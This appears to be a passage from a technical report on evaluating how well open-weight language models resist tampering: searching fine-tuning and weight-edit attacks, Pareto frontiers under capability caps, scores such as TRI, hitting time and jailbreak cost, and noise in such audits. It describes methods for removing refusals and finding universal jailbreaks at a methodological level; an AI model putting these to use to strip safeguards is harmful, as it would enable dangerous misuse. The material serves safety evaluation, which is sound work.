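With 40 trials, random search has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent, of trying at least one of the best 5 per cent of settings. That is fairly high for a method that learns nothing from its results. The chance of hitting the best 1 per cent is only about 33 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent would take about 300 trials. An optimiser should need fewer, but the formula doesn't apply to it directly because each new trial depends on the earlier ones.

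"The best 5 per cent" also means the best 5 per cent of the range the tester chose to search, which may contain no strong attack. Hossain and colleagues ran three 70-trial searches on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first, the best harm scores were around 0.63. Widening the range to include other training algorithms produced nothing stronger. Giving the attack more harmful examples, a number the search itself did not vary, raised the best scores to around 0.7 at similar levels of general ability. More trials with the original number of examples would not necessarily have achieved this. A report on a search should therefore list what the tester held constant as well as the number of trials.

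### Reading the frontier

When the search ends, the tester has a pair of numbers for each trial. Here are six invented trials:

| Trial | Capability loss (%) | Harm score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 0.35 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 0.30 | No, B beats it |
| D | 8 | 0.70 | Yes |
| E | 9 | 0.65 | No, D beats it |
| F | 25 | 0.90 | Yes |

The frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, consists of the trials that no other trial dominates. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) defines one set of settings as dominating another if it is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one. An attacker wants high harm and low capability loss. Trial B produced more harm than C with less capability loss, so B dominates C and no attacker would choose C. Trial D dominates E in the same way. No trial dominates A, B, D or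 F, so these four form the frontier.

Which attack counts as the best depends on the capability cap:

- With a cap of 5 per cent, the best attack is B, with a harm score of 0.35.
- With a cap of 10 per cent, it is D, with 0.70.
- With no cap, it is F, with 0.90.

The same model looks fairly resistant, badly compromised or almost defenceless depending on the cap, which is a good reason to publish the whole frontier even if the headline result uses only one.

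The frontier should be drawn as a staircase, flat from each point until the next one. A straight line between B and D would suggest a harm score of about 0.63 at a capability loss of 7 per cent, but no trial achieved that, and the best known attack at that loss is still B. A long flat stretch may mean that no better attack exists there, or that the search tried few attacks there.

The graph should also include the original model, at zero capability loss, so that readers can separate the effect of tampering from weakness the model already had. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, for example, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 for harm before any tampering and 0.90 after the worst attack, so much of the height of its frontier comes from weak safety training at the start.

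The tester should keep the dominated trials as well. D beats E by one percentage point of capability loss and 0.05 of harm, and differences that small could easily reverse in a second measurement.

### Searching with two goals

The search method affects how accurate a frontier is, but not how to read it. The search can optimise both measures at once, or optimise harm alone and apply the cap afterwards.

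In the first design, the optimiser receives both numbers for each trial and tries to improve the frontier as a whole. A trial counts as good if few others dominate it. In the invented example, A would count as good even though it did almost no harm, because no other trial did more harm with so little capability loss. The advantage is that the optimiser searches for strong attacks at every level of capability loss, so readers can apply their own caps later.

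The drawback is that it spends trials on parts of the frontier that may not be useful. An attacker has little use for an attack that barely changes the model or one that ruins it. *A Flexible Framework for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization using Random Scalarizations* (2018) makes the general point that exploring only part of the frontier is sometimes better, which is a serious consideration with a budget of 40 trials.

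A tester could instead combine the two measures into one score, for example by subtracting a penalty from the harm score for each percentage point of capability lost. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) warns that choosing the weights for such a score is hard without knowing the problem well. With a penalty of 0.02 per point, D is the best of the six trials, at 0.54. With a penalty of 0.01, F beats D by 0.65 to 0.62. A capability cap is also somewhat arbitrary, but it is easier to explain.

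Hossain and colleagues used the second design in TAMPERBENCH. In each 40-trial search, the optimiser's only objective was to maximise the harm score. The researchers applied their 10 per cent cap afterwards, when they chose which trial to report. This procedure is simple, and changing the cap requires no new trials.

Its weakness is that the optimiser does not take the cap into account. In the invented example, if the optimiser puts the two most harmful trials, F and D, in its better group, it will try more settings like theirs. If the tester later applies a cap of 5 per cent, both trials are inadmissible and the search has concentrated on the wrong area. Even with a cap of 10 per cent, F still leads the optimiser to try settings that damage the model too much.

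Watanabe and Hutter (2022) analyse this problem in *c-TPE* and propose a remedy. Their version of the estimator keeps adding trials to the better group, in order of score, until the group contains enough trials that meet the cap. With a cap of 5 per cent, the better group in the example would have to extend at least as far as B. The program also estimates a second pair of densities, one for trials that meet the cap and one for trials that don't, and combines the ratios from the two pairs. If nearly every trial meets the cap, the second ratio has almost no influence.

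They compared this method with one that ignored the limits, using 27 combinations of benchmark and type of limit. When only 10 per cent of settings met each limit, the method that accounted for the limits won all 27 comparisons. When 90 per cent of settings met each limit, it won 14, lost 11 and tied 2 after 50 trials. Ignoring a limit therefore hurts the search mainly when few settings meet it.

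The overall share of permitted settings can still be misleading, because an optimiser concentrates on the best-scoring ones. On one family of benchmarks, 90 per cent of all settings met each limit, but only 59 per cent of the best-scoring tenth did. In an attack search, the corresponding measure is how often the most harmful settings also wreck the model.

These benchmarks involved ordinary machine-learning tasks with limits on running time and network size, so they don't show how much TAMPERBENCH's results would change with a different optimiser. The mechanism should still apply, because Hossain and colleagues found unconstrained attacks that destroyed most of a model's general ability.

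Suppose a tenth of all settings meet the cap, and the tester wants one of the best 5 per cent of those. Only 0.5 per cent of all settings then qualify, so 40 random trials have about an 18 per cent chance of finding one, compared with 87 per cent when there is no cap. A search that tends to pick damaging settings could do worse than random trials.

For this reason, a report should give the number of trials that met the cap. If only six out of 40 did, the tester has searched the permitted area with six trials. When the cap is fixed in advance and the budget is small, an optimiser that accounts for the cap is the better choice. To publish a full curve, the tester should use one that optimises both measures. TAMPERBENCH's method is most defensible when it still finds a harmful attack under the cap, because then it doesn't matter that a better search might have found the attack sooner.

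### What success and failure prove

A successful trial proves that an attack exists, even if the optimiser found it by chance. The tester has the settings and the altered model, so another team can repeat the attack and check the scores.

A search that finds no strong attack may have missed one between the settings it tried or outside their range. The frontier therefore gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. If a seventh trial in the invented example has a capability loss of 4 per cent and a harm score of 0.60, the best harm score under the 5 per cent cap rises from 0.35 to 0.60, although the model hasn't changed. As long as the earlier scores stay fixed, further trials can only raise the frontier or leave it where it is, so a developer who stops early will always get a result that looks at least as safe as the one from a longer search.

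When an optimiser picks the highest of 40 success scores, it will tend to pick a trial that was partly lucky or that happened to suit the particular requests in the test. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* notes that estimating how well the chosen settings perform requires a separate test set that the search has not used. The tester should therefore score the winning attack again on new harmful requests. Data sets can easily overlap. Qi and colleagues found that 75.3 per cent of the examples in the original RepNoise test also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it.

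Exhaustive testing would remove the uncertainty about failed searches, but Casper and colleagues say it would take far too much computing, even for ordinary fine-tuning. No one yet knows in general which settings a tester must try and which are redundant. Qi and colleagues recommend attacks designed for the particular defence, like the one that got past TAR's unstable first steps. A generic search might find such an attack if its range happened to include the right settings, but a tester who understands the defence can include them deliberately.

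A developer can still make a useful claim after a failed search by stating its limits, though no search can establish a claim as broad as "resistant to fine-tuning." Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and nobody takes it to mean that the safe can't be opened. The equivalent claim for a model would name the categories of attack, the range of settings, the number of trials, the computing time and the capability cap, and give the highest harm score the search found.

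## Turning the frontier into one score

A frontier shows how much harm an attacker can get at each level of capability loss, but people who compare models usually want a single number. If one model's frontier is lower than another's at every level, that model is more resistant by any sensible score. But if the frontiers cross, the ranking depends on which score is used.

### What a good score needs

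A score should be comparable across models. The tester has to use the same attacks, search budget, judge and benchmarks for each model, and adding a third model should not change how the other two rank.

An attack should not count as a success if it leaves the model writing gibberish, and a developer should not earn a good score by releasing a model that could do very little to begin with.

The score should also be stable, so that small changes in the setup, such as a slightly different cap, don't reorder the models. Finally, a reader should be able to tell from it how much harmful help an attacker could get, or how much effort that would take.

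### Worst harm under a fixed cap

Hossain and colleagues use worst harm under a 10 per cent capability cap as their headline score. It measures how harmful the search could make the model while keeping it working about as well as the original.

The trouble starts when frontiers cross. Here are the highest harm scores for two invented models:

| Capability loss allowed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
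| Less than 2% | 0 | 0 |
| From 2% to just under 10% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10% or more | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A looks more resistant than B when the loss of ability is capped at 5 per cent (0.20 against 0.50), but less resistant when the cap is 10 per cent (0.80 against 0.60). Both rankings are correct because they apply to different attackers. Someone who needs nearly all of the model's ability will get more harm out of B, while someone who can give up a tenth of it will get more out of A.

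The score can also be unstable when the cap is near a step in the frontier. Suppose a second run of the benchmark puts A's strongest attack at a capability loss of 10.3 per cent instead of 10. That attack now exceeds the 10 per cent cap and no longer counts, so A's score falls from 0.80 to 0.20 and the ranking reverses. Reporting the score at two or three caps would reveal the problem.

Models' worst-case scores also tend to be close together, because the most harmful of several hundred attacks is usually very harmful. Hossain and colleagues found worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90 for all the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also report the average over the malicious attacks, to indicate how much searching an attacker might have to do. For the same models, this average was between 0.82 and 0.85, so it separates them no better. The average also depends on which attacks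 are included, and adding a weak one lowers it without making any model safer.

*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) reviews research that uses automated search to solve software problems with several goals. It judges whether a measure suits a problem by the decision-maker's preferences. For example, a decision-maker may want more of one thing as long as another has reached a set level, which has the same form as a capability cap. Only one of the studies in the review scored its results that way. A capped score is a good choice when the tester can say which attacker the cap represents.

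### Area under the frontier

A tester who doesn't want to pick a cap can use the area under the frontier, which reflects the whole curve. Researchers who study problems with several goals call this area the hypervolume and measure it from a reference point. For an attack frontier, that point would be zero harm at the largest capability loss the tester wants to consider. A larger area means the attacker has better options, so the model with the smaller area is more resistant.

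If the range extends to a capability loss of L per cent, where L is at least 10, the areas for the two invented models are:

area A = 0.20 × 8 + 0.80 × (L − 10)

area B = 0.50 × 8 + 0.60 × (L − 10)

With a range of 20 per cent, A has an area of 9.6 and B has 10.0, so A looks slightly better. The areas are equal at 22 per cent. With a range of 30 per cent, A has 17.6 and B has 16.0, so B looks better.

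Dividing the area by the range gives an average harm score, which is 0.48 for A and 0.50 for B when the range is 20 per cent. This is the score an attacker could expect to achieve if the loss they would tolerate were equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The area is therefore a measure of risk under that assumption, which nobody has tested.

Its main advantage is strict monotonicity, which means that if one set of results dominates another, the dominating set always has the larger area. A frontier that is above another throughout the range will therefore always score higher. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey of the measure, attributes its popularity largely to this property.

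When frontiers cross, the reference point can decide the result. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example in which two sets of solutions have areas of 44 and 40 with one reference point, but 48 and 49 with another. *R2 v2* (2024) explains that a distant reference point gives too much weight to the ends of the frontier, while a close one leaves out every result beyond it. In an attack search, if the range ran to a capability loss of 100 per cent, nine tenths of its width would cover attacks that exceed a 10 per cent cap on that loss, and much of that width would cover models that barely work.

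A common solution is to calculate the range from the results. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) places the reference point beyond the worst value on the frontier, by a tenth of the distance between the best and worst values. For A and B, whose capability losses run from 2 to 10 per cent, the range would end at 10.8 per cent, and A would look better. If the tester then added a third model, whose frontier included an extremely harmful attack with a loss of 25 per cent, the range would end at 27.3 per cent and B would look better, although neither A nor B had changed. A public ranking should therefore use a fixed range.

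It should also state the range. Of the 48 studies in the software engineering review that used the area, 23 gave no reference point, so readers could not check whether a different one would have changed the outcome.

In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) used the area for a problem close to tamper testing. They ranked unlearning methods by the area under a frontier of forgetting against general ability. They point out that most comparisons use one finished model per method, which shows only one point of its trade-off, and that the rule for choosing that model can change which method appears best. Their frontiers show what a developer can achieve, so a larger area is better. They did not measure what an attacker could recover.

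### The tamper resistance integral

The frontier records only the result of each attack. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) score what happens during the attack. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 training steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

They measure a model before a fine-tuning attack and then every 100 steps. Safety, S, is the share of hazardous biology questions in the WMDP benchmark that the model gets wrong. Capability, C, is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, adds up the product of the two over an attack of T steps:

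TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) × C(t) dt

The published values are all below 1, so they must be averages over the attack rather than totals. A high value means the model stayed both safe and capable.

Multiplying safety and capability at each step is stricter than multiplying their averages at the end. For example, a model that is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the attack, then fully capable but unsafe for the second half, averages 0.5 on both. The product of the averages is 0.25, but the integral is 0 because the model was never safe and capable at the same time.

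Dahlgren and Muhamed ran four attacks of 500 steps on each of 11 models:

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.212 |
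| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with TAR | 0.145 |

The table includes two defences besides TAR. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal representations while it learns to behave safely, and representation rerouting disrupts the model's representations of hazardous knowledge.

The differences in the middle of the table are too small to support a ranking. When the researchers halved the number of examples in each training step, the TRI of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.314 to 0.292. They call the score stable because this drop of 0.022 is small compared with the table's full range of 0.213. That is reasonable for models far apart in the table, but neighbours from third to sixth place differ by less than 0.022. The researchers also report that latent adversarial training beat the undefended model, but the lead was only 0.005. The undefended model was Llama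 3.1 and the defended one was built on Llama 3, so even a larger lead might have come from the different starting models.

A more basic problem is that the integral measures how safe and capable a model is during the attack, not how much the attack changes it. Suppose an ordinary model already gets 55 per cent of the hazardous questions right and 70 per cent of the general ones, and the attack changes neither score. Its TRI is 0.45 × 0.70, or about 0.315, almost the same as for Llama 3.1 8B, even though it had no safeguard on its biology knowledge to lose. Dahlgren and Muhamed define tamper resistance in terms of recovering knowledge that a developer has removed, but most models in the table are ordinary releases without such a defence.

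The score also gives some credit to guessing. A model that picked answers at random from four options would score 0.75 on safety and 0.25 on capability, for a TRI of about 0.19. That is close to Llama 3.2 1B's score and higher than the TAR model's.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, avoid this in a similar score for unlearning. They also multiply forgetting by general ability, but first correct for guessing. If R is accuracy on a test with four options, the corrected value is:

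corrected ability = (R − 0.25) / 0.75

They set negative results to zero, so a model that does no better than guessing scores zero no matter how much it has forgotten. The same correction would improve the TRI with little extra work.

The TRI is unsuitable as the target of an attack search. An optimiser could minimise it by destroying the model, since a capability of zero makes the product zero. The capped score rules out such attacks.

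### Credit for collapse

The two scores differ most for a defence that makes the model useless when someone attacks it. Under a cap, the ruined copies don't count as successful attacks, so the defence scores well, but under the TRI the loss of capability lowers its score.

The TAR version of Llama 3 came last in the table for this reason. During the attacks its average safety was 0.917, the highest value Dahlgren and Muhamed mention, but its average capability was only 0.144. They conclude that TAR sacrifices the model's usefulness for safety.

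The safety figure looks better than it is. It means the model got 8.3 per cent of the hazardous questions right, whereas guessing among four options would get 25 per cent. Ignorance alone can't explain a result that far below chance. More likely, the model often failed to give a valid answer, which would also help to explain its low score on the general benchmarks.

This model's exact TRI is uncertain because *TAMPERTEST* gives 0.145 in its table and 0.161 in its text. Neither figure is consistent with the model's average capability of 0.144, which the integral can't exceed because safety can't exceed 1. The model would rank last with either figure.

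For an attacker, an attack fails if it leaves the model unusable, and some developers design defences to make this happen. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) presents one such defence and describes a related one, CTRAP, which simulates harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to respond to it by producing a fixed token. The TRI would give such a defence a low score when it works as intended.

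Dahlgren and Muhamed made this choice because they count a model as tamper resistant only if its general abilities also survive the attack. Many people fine-tune open-weight models for legitimate purposes, and a model that stopped working whenever anyone trained it would be of little use to them. But the way to detect that problem is to fine-tune the model on harmless data and check whether it still works. Its capability during a harmful attack mostly affects the attacker.

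Both scores miss when the ability disappeared. Suppose two developers start from a model with a capability of 0.60 and add different defences:

| | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| Capability at release | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Capability during the attack | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Lost before the attack | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Lost during the attack | 0.05 | 0.43 |

If the collapse comes early and safety is the same, the TRI will be low for both defences. The capped score will be good for both, because a 10 per cent cap relative to the released model rules out the attack in each case. But Defence X has ruined the model for its legitimate users, while Defence Y has left it almost intact for them and useless to the attacker.

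TAR seems to share at least some of Defence X's problem. Hossain and colleagues found that a TAR version of Llama 3 was far less accurate than the undefended model before any attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed may have tested a different TAR release, and the benchmarks differ, so one result can't be subtracted from the other. Still, the finding makes it likely that a good part of the missing ability was lost before the attack began.

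A tester can settle this by measuring the undefended model, the defended model at release, and the tampered copy on the same benchmark. The defence should get credit only for a collapse that the attack caused, and that credit should be provisional because an attacker may be able to reverse the collapse by continuing to train. Dahlgren and Muhamed saw models partly recover during an attack, and Qi and colleagues found that TAR offered little resistance after the unstable first steps of training.

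### How long the attack takes

Instead of asking how much harm an attacker can do, a score can measure the effort needed to reach a given amount. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* defines the hitting time of an attack as the number of training steps until its loss falls to a target ε. The loss measures the model's error on the examples the attacker trains it on. In symbols:

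τ = min { t : E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε }

Here θₜ stands for the model's weights after t steps, L is the loss, and E is an average over the attack's randomness. If the loss never reaches the target, the hitting time is infinite. With several attacks, we take the smallest hitting time, so the definition suits a search for the best attack.

The score does not require the tampered model to be useful, though a tester can require this by accepting only attacks that reduce the model's capability by no more than a set limit. A low loss also does not show that the model has learned something that generalizes. In one of the paper's experiments, a model reached 69 per cent accuracy on the questions used in the attack but only 54 per cent on new ones. A target based on new questions would be closer to what an attacker wants.

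Hitting time can also change when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, a × b. The weights a = 1, b = 1 and the weights a = 4, b = 0.25 both give an output of 1. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a small step changes the product in proportion to a² + b². This sum is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second, so the second model learns about eight times as fast.

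The paper reports the same effect in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model initially took a median of 125 steps to reach 60 per cent accuracy on the attack's questions, while a comparison model built from filtered data took 150. After the researchers rescaled some of the first model's weights without changing its answers, it took 225 steps, which reversed the ranking. A developer could therefore improve a model's hitting time without making it any safer, since an attacker could easily undo the rescaling. To prevent this, the tester has to let the attacks include rescaling too.

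Steps are also a poor unit of effort when models differ in size. The computation needed to process a word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a step on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about ten times as much computation as the same step on a 7-billion-parameter one. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses. The paper studies jailbreaks, but its measures would also apply to tampering. One is the computation needed for attacks to succeed in half of all cases. Another, derived from the area under a curve of success against computation, is the attacker's average gain per unit of computation.

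Counting operations makes different kinds of attacks comparable and doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware. But it leaves out the work of finding the attack. If a search needs 40 trials to find settings that work in 100 steps, the attacker has run far more than 100 steps.

### What the attack costs in money

A score expressed as a price is easy to understand and can include the cost of the search as well as the successful attack. The best-known example is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which the non-profit AI research organisation FAR.AI published in July 2026. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The paper calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

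The leaderboard covers prompts that were fixed in advance and sent to models running on their developers' servers. The researchers left out methods that adapt to the model's replies. They also didn't change any weights, so the results don't measure tamper resistance. The useful part for an attack search is the leaderboard's pricing method.

The researchers combined published techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks. The universal jailbreaks they found cost an average of $58 each for Grok 4.5 and $278 each for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

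An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the researchers also modelled the cost of finding the first. Their attacker tries each candidate on a few requests, drops it if it does badly, and tests the survivors thoroughly. The expected cost is roughly:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × number of candidates tried

Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, the quick test takes 8 attempts, and a tenth of candidates go on to a full test of 103 attempts, including the first 8. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts. If one candidate in 50 works, the expected cost of finding one is about $44. The researchers then raise this figure if the successful jailbreaks are very similar, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten different tricks.

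The two methods can give very different prices. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, while the modelled cost of the first universal jailbreak in the same field is $206.

Prices also changed a lot when Timm and colleagues changed the assumptions. With different versions of the quick test, or none at all, the median cost across fields ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5, and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok was cheapest at every setting they tried, followed by Gemini, and the other two cost much more than either. The stable order is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the details of the cost model, but the wide price ranges are a good reason not to rely on any single dollar figure.

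No attack succeeded on either of the top two models, so both have the same lower bound of $14,200 and their order is unknown. The bound is based on the statistical rule that if none of 1,000 candidates works, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 candidates of that kind would. More failed attempts would raise the bound even if the model didn't change. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so the measure can't rank them.

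The sensitivity tests also kept the same pool of jailbreaks. When an experienced tester chose 500 combinations by hand, the number of universal jailbreaks rose from 63 to 385 for Grok 4.5 and from 18 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok had 3.5 times as many as Gemini before the change and about 1.7 times as many after it. FAR.AI says its prices assume an attacker with its own tools and measure how hard an attack is to find, rather than what anyone would pay for it.

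For an open-weight model, the tester would replace the price of an attempt with the cost of computing and scoring a trial, plus the cost of any data that is hard to get. The result would be the price for the first attacker only, because once that person publishes the tampered model, everyone else can download it for almost nothing. A high price can therefore delay the first harmful copy, but it doesn't limit how many people eventually use one.

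### The frontier and the number

These problems make a strong case for publishing the whole frontier. Readers can then apply the cap that fits the attacker they have in mind and see whether a ranking depends on one trial near a threshold. They can do neither with a single score, because the frontier can't be recovered from it.

The argument for a single score is that people still have to make decisions. A developer either releases a model or doesn't, and a buyer choosing among 20 models can't compare 20 curves by eye. Ehghaghi and colleagues say they reduced their own curves to single numbers because the curves are rich in detail but hard to compare systematically. Choosing the score in advance also makes it harder for a developer to publish a curve and then point to whichever part looks best.

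The most practical option is to publish the frontier and base the headline score on the worst harm under a cap fixed before the search. Of the five candidates, this score has the clearest meaning, and its main faults are easy to detect. Results at a lower and a higher cap show whether the ranking is stable, and comparing the capability of the undefended and released models shows whether the defence itself reduced capability. An estimate of the compute required can be reported too, since a harm score doesn't show how hard the attack was.

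When frontiers cross, the report can give each ranking with the range of caps for which it holds. For the two invented models, A is more resistant at caps from 2 per cent to just under 10 per cent, and B is more resistant at caps of 10 per cent or more.

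## Checking whether the score can be trusted

A resistance score is of little use if a second team testing the same model in nearly the same way would get a very different score. Richard Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, an audit from November 2026, gives detailed evidence of how much these scores vary. Young examined whether newer open-weight models keep more of their refusals under attack than older ones do. The answer changed with the model family, the kind of attack, the random numbers used in the search, the judge, the test prompts and the cap.

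### How the audit worked

Young compared an older and a newer model in each of five pairs, with the two releases 9 to 23 months apart. The models in four of the pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth pair consists of two smaller Qwen models.

All the attacks were weight edits. An edit's rank is the number of independent directions in which it changes a block of weights, so higher-rank edits can make more complicated changes. Young applied three low-rank edits and one higher-rank edit to every model, and a fourth low-rank edit to the small pair.

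Each search had 100 trials, the first 30 random. The program scored each trial by using keywords to count refusals on 100 harmful prompts and by measuring first-token KL divergence from the original model on 100 harmless prompts. Among the trials with a divergence of at most 0.1, Young picked the one with the fewest refusals. The model from that trial then answered 972 harmful prompts set aside for the final test, and WildGuard, a model trained to label refusals and harmful answers, judged its answers. The residual refusal is the share of answers WildGuard labelled as refusals, and a high share makes the model look resistant.

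The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points:

| Pair | Before editing | After low-rank edits (average) | After the higher-rank edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer models were not consistently more resistant than their predecessors. The difference in how much refusal they kept ranged from 1 point less to 37 points more after low-rank edits, and from 26 points less to 34 points more after the higher-rank edit. Someone who tested only the OLMo pair with low-rank edits would have concluded that newer models are much harder to attack, while the Mistral pair would have suggested no change.

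In the column for unedited models, the newer small Qwen model already refused 16 points more than the older one, so its 17-point lead after low-rank edits is poor evidence that its refusals last better. In the Mistral pair, the newer model started 18 points ahead and lost the whole lead. The models in a pair also differ in size, design and training data, so even a reliable difference would not show that better safety training caused it.

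### Repeating the search with another seed

The seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, determines the random trials at the start of the search, and those influence every later choice. Young repeated all ten searches on the small pair with a second seed. Residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. With the second seed, the newer model's lead fell from 14.2 points to zero for the higher-rank edit and grew from 4 points to 30 for one of the low-rank edits.

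Ordinary error bars would not have revealed this, because they account for chance in which prompts are in the test but not for chance in the attack search. With 972 prompts, the standard error of a refusal rate is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 972), or 1.6 percentage points.

Young estimated the search's share from the ten repeats. If d is the difference between the two results for one search, and n is the number of repeated searches, the standard deviation of a single result is:

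σ = √( Σd² / 2n )

The 2 is there because each difference contains the noise of two searches. The estimated standard deviation for one search was 9.2 points. Comparing two models also takes two searches, so the standard deviation of the difference is 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. Young treated a difference of more than twice that, about 26 points, as larger than the noise. Only 5 of the 16 comparisons in the four larger pairs exceeded that threshold.

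Even those five are uncertain. A refusal rate has less room to vary near 0 or 100 per cent, and when Young allowed for this, only one comparison passed. In that comparison, the older OLMo model refused 3.6 per cent of the prompts after a low-rank edit, and the newer one refused 65.0 per cent. Ten repeats were too few to show which noise estimate was better. Both estimates also depend on models of 4 and 7 billion parameters being as noisy as models several times larger, which Young searched only once each.

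The low-rank column averages at least three searches per model, which reduces the noise in a comparison from 13 points to about 7.5. The OLMo increase of 36.9 points is well above that. The higher-rank column has only one search per model, and Gemma's fall of 26.0 points is barely outside the noise under the simpler estimate and well within it under the other.

Comparisons between kinds of edit were more consistent than comparisons between models. In the repeated searches, the kind of edit accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in residual refusal on the older small model and 88 per cent on the newer one. A single search is therefore more reliable for comparing the strength of attacks than the safety of models.

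Results can also change after the search ends. Young rebuilt the selected models from their saved settings and scored them again on the search prompts. Among the eight larger models with the higher-rank edit, refusal counts changed by 5 to 9 out of 100 for the four rebuilt on a different type of graphics processor, and by at most 2 for the four rebuilt on the original machine. The files of five edited Gemma models lacked a line of configuration, so the software ran them differently from the original. Their measured KL divergence was between 0.40 and 0.49, but fell to between 0.07 and 0.11 when the line was restored, with the weights unchanged. It is safest to measure the finished file with the same software as the original, rather than rely on the search's records.

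### The luck of the best trial

Luck inflates the winning trial's score. Suppose 40 trials are equally harmful, and each measured score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The highest of the 40 scores will be about 2.2s too high on average. With 100 trials, it will be about 2.5s too high.

For example, if a harm score is the average of 313 answers whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, then s is 0.3/√313, or about 0.017. The winner will look about 0.037 more harmful than it is. That error is nearly as large as the 0.04 range of worst-case scores that Hossain and colleagues found among undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It affects the ranking of the models less than their scores, because every model's winner gets a similar boost.

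Real searches should have a smaller bias than this when one attack is clearly stronger than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which trial wins. The bias should also be smaller when trials use the same prompts, because they share some of their noise. If the prompts happen to be easy, all 40 scores go up together, which doesn't affect which trial wins.

The rebuilt models in the audit show the effect on a small scale. Young's search looked for the lowest refusal count, so luck would make the selected counts too low. On a second measurement with the same prompts, 27 of the 46 models refused more often, 10 less often and 9 as often as before. The median rise was one refusal in 100.

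New prompts made a larger difference. After every edit, the newer small Qwen model refused less than the older one on the search prompts but more on the final test prompts. This reversal can't be attributed to selection alone, because the final test also used a different judge. Still, ranking the two models by the search's own counts would have put them in the wrong order.

### Sampling error at the cap

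Noise in the measured capability loss can also decide which attacks meet the cap. Under the 10 per cent relative cap that Hossain and colleagues applied to 560 questions, a model with 45 per cent accuracy, about the level of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, may lose 4.5 percentage points. The standard error of one accuracy score is:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 560) ≈ 0.021

The loss is the difference between two such scores. If their errors are independent, its standard error is √2 times as large as a single score's, or about 3 points, so the maximum permitted loss is only about 1.5 standard errors. An attack that did no damage would be measured as exceeding the cap about 6 per cent of the time, and one that really removed 15 per cent of the model's accuracy would pass about one time in five.

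These mistakes don't balance out in a search, because the search returns the most harmful trial that passes. If more harmful attacks also tend to do more damage, the trials that pass by luck will often be among the most harmful. An error in the original model's score is worse, because it affects every comparison. If the original scores 2 points too low, the cap becomes looser for all 40 trials.

The tester can reduce the error at no extra cost by comparing answers question by question. Suppose that 50 questions are answered correctly only by the original, and 25 only by the tampered copy. The net loss is 25 questions, again about 4.5 points, and its standard error is:

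√(50 + 25 − 25²/560) / 560 ≈ 0.015

When the two models' results are paired by question, the same loss is about three standard errors, because questions that both models get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Pairing only requires the tester to save the result for each question. Without it, the tester would need about 2,240 questions to get the same precision.

### Judges that disagree

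The keyword counts that guided Young's searches looked accurate on average. When the program checked the first 100 tokens of each answer, the average refusal rate it measured across the 42 main edited models was within half a point of WildGuard's. But this was because errors in both directions cancelled out. For a single model, the two methods differed by 7 points on average. For Gemma-4-31B after the higher-rank edit, the refusal rate was 22.3 per cent by keyword count and 0.6 per cent by WildGuard.

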